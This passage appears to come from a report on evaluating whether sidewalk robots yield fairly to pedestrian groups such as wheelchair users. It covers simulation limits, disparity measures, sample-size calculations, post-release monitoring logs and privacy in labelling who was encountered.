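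A mannequin standing in for a pedestrian doesn't get startled, change its mind or lose time, so it can't show how much trouble the robot causes people. It may also be easier or harder to detect than a person. Many dummies have rigid legs, so when one is dragged along on a platform, a leg-detecting laser doesn't detect anything like a human stride.

Simulated people can make test results misleading in the same way. When Vaglio and colleagues trained their planner with disc-shaped pedestrians and tested it among simulated people with moving legs, its Yielding Score fell from 32.4 to 2.9 per cent. The share of runs in which it hit an obstacle or drove into someone in front of it rose from 3.3 to 24.5 per cent. They would probably have missed much of this problem if they had also used discs in the test.

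Simulation is useful for finding faults quickly and for checking that a software update hasn't broken anything. It can't replace recruiting people from a rare group. Ten thousand runs with one simulated wheelchair user can precisely measure how the robot responds to that simulation, but a real wheelchair may steer very differently.

### Calculating a group disparity

To find disparities, the team calculates each measure separately for each group and compares the results. Suppose a trial with 140 encounters with people on foot and 140 with wheelchair users produces these invented figures.

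| Measure | On foot | Wheelchair users | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield rate | 95% (133 of 140) | 85% (119 of 140) | 10 points lower |
| Average clearance | 0.40 m | 0.55 m | 0.15 m more |
| Average delay | 0.3 s | 2.4 s | 2.1 s longer |
| Person's share of the avoidance | 30% | 55% | 25 points more |

This robot is more considerate towards wheelchair users if judged by clearance, but every other measure shows the opposite. The most likely explanation is that wheelchair users created the wider gap themselves by stopping early or backing up. The team should give more weight to delay and to the person's share of the avoidance, because these measure the burden on the person.

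The way a team words a disparity can make it sound large or small. The company could truthfully say that its robot yields to wheelchair users 89 per cent as often as to people on foot, while a critic could truthfully say that it fails to yield to them three times as often. If the team publishes the yield rate for each group and the number of encounters, readers can calculate either figure. They can also calculate the uncertainty, which here puts the true gap between about 3 and 17 percentage points.

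The team should report the delay for the worst-affected tenth of each group as well as the group's average. An average delay of 2.4 seconds among wheelchair users could mean that each of them lost 2.4 seconds, or that one in ten lost 24 seconds and the rest lost nothing.

Testers should also choose one or two main measures in advance. Using all six measures to compare each of five groups with people on foot makes 30 comparisons. At the usual 5 per cent level, one or two would look significant by chance even if the robot treated everyone alike.

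### How many encounters a test needs

A small trial can easily miss a serious disparity. Suppose the true yield rates are p₁ for one group and p₂ for the other. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent level, the team needs roughly this many encounters with each group:

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the chosen 80 per cent power and 5 per cent significance level. For a fall from 95 to 85 per cent, the part in square brackets is 0.0475 + 0.1275 = 0.175, and the difference squared is 0.01, which gives 137. A slightly more exact formula gives 140. Halving the gap, to a fall from 95 to 90 per cent, roughly triples the number.

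| Yield rates to tell apart | Encounters needed with each group |
|---|---|
| 95% and 75% | About 50 |
| 95% and 85% | About 140 |
| 95% and 90% | About 435 |

These figures assume that every encounter involves a different person. If each participant has ten encounters, and results from the same person are even slightly correlated (0.1), the team needs 1.9 times as many encounters. For the middle row, that means each group needs about 266 encounters, spread across 27 people.

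Pirk and colleagues suggest that batches of up to 30 runs are enough for meaningful results. That holds for their comparison of two planners, whose average ratings differed by 2.1 points on a five-point scale. But a trial with 30 encounters per group would miss a fall in yield rate from 95 to 85 per cent about three times in four. They also based this on 90 runs with a single participant, so it doesn't show how much people differ.

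The problem is much worse for rare groups. If one passer-by in 200 uses a wheelchair, a robot on an ordinary pavement has to meet 28,000 people to collect 140 encounters with wheelchair users. About 53 encounters would be enough if they could be compared with thousands of encounters with people on foot, but collecting them would still take more than 10,000 passers-by. Recruiting 27 wheelchair users is far quicker, and it lets testers find the problem before the robot goes out.

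A clean record with a few people is weak evidence that a robot yields reliably. A robot that yields in all 12 encounters with guide-dog users could still be failing up to 22 per cent of the time. The team should publish that upper limit rather than write that it found no problem.

If the team can't recruit enough people, it can combine groups that need similar things from the robot, such as users of walking frames and crutches. Putting all disabled people in one group would be a mistake, because good results for cane users could hide bad ones for scooter users. The team should fix some failures after seeing them once, such as the robot stopping on the kerb ramp while a wheelchair user is in the road, rather than wait for another 139 encounters.

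### Monitoring after release

Most research on social navigation takes place in simulations and laboratories, as Brown and colleagues point out, so the first months on a real pavement are partly a test whether or not the company calls them one. For each encounter, the operator should log:

- the software version and type of place
- the distance at which the robot first detected the person
- when it began to yield, and how
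- the smallest gap and the shortest predicted time to collision
- how long it stood still in a narrow place
- any contact, and any takeover by a human operator.

Day and Karamouzas treat a predicted collision less than 1.5 seconds away as potentially dangerous, which would be a reasonable starting definition of a near miss.

The log has a serious gap because a robot can't record an encounter with somebody it didn't detect. If it misses children more often than adults, the log will leave out those failures. Someone therefore has to review a random sample of the raw video, or watch the robot from across the street, and compare what they see with the log.

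Operators should publish the number of encounters as well as failures, so that outsiders can calculate the failure rate, which the Chicago petition couldn't provide. A quarterly table of trips, encounters, contacts, near misses, long stops and complaints would be enough, as long as outsiders can check a sample. After an incident, the company should restage the encounter with the corrected software and publish the result. Otherwise, someone like Li Gordon-Washington, whom an Avride robot bumped in Philadelphia, can't tell whether the company's changes worked.

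Reporting an incident should also take less than the half-day it took her. Each robot could carry a large identification number and a phone number that accepts calls and texts, with raised lettering for people who can't see them. The operator would pass every report to the regulator, including those it disputes.

The company also needs to decide in advance what will trigger an investigation. A robot that yields 95 per cent of the time, as required, would fail about three times on average in 53 encounters with wheelchair users. It would fail seven or more times by chance in less than one in 50 such sets of encounters, so seven failures should be enough to start an investigation. The team should repeat the original trials after every software update.

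### Recording who was there

Checking whether a robot yields evenly requires knowing which groups people belong to, but recording this for every passer-by would create a file on strangers' health and race without their consent. Liu and colleagues argue that privacy safeguards alone can make a robot's decisions fairer. They could show this only because they had written each person's age, sex and origin into the test.

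Automatic labels could hide a real difference in how often a robot yields to different groups. Suppose a robot meets 20,000 people, of whom 100 use wheelchairs. Its software recognises all 100 but also mistakes 1 per cent of everyone else for wheelchair users, perhaps because they are pushing prams. That adds 199 wrong labels, so two thirds of the people logged as wheelchair users are not. If the true gap in yield rate were 10 percentage points, the measured gap would be only about 3, and the company might conclude that it had no problem.

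It is better to collect group membership in the trials, where participants can describe themselves and agree to the use of their data. On the street, the robots' logs can be limited to widths, speeds and distances. An outside auditor can label people's apparent group by hand in a small random sample of video. These labels should include race, which a trial with a few dozen volunteers may be too small to examine. The auditor should keep the labels from the company, delete them after the analysis, and publish only totals.

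Even totals can identify someone when a group is small. If a report lists one near miss with a scooter user on a named street in a given week, neighbours may know who it was. The auditor can combine streets or months until each figure covers several people, and ask the person concerned before publishing details of a single case.
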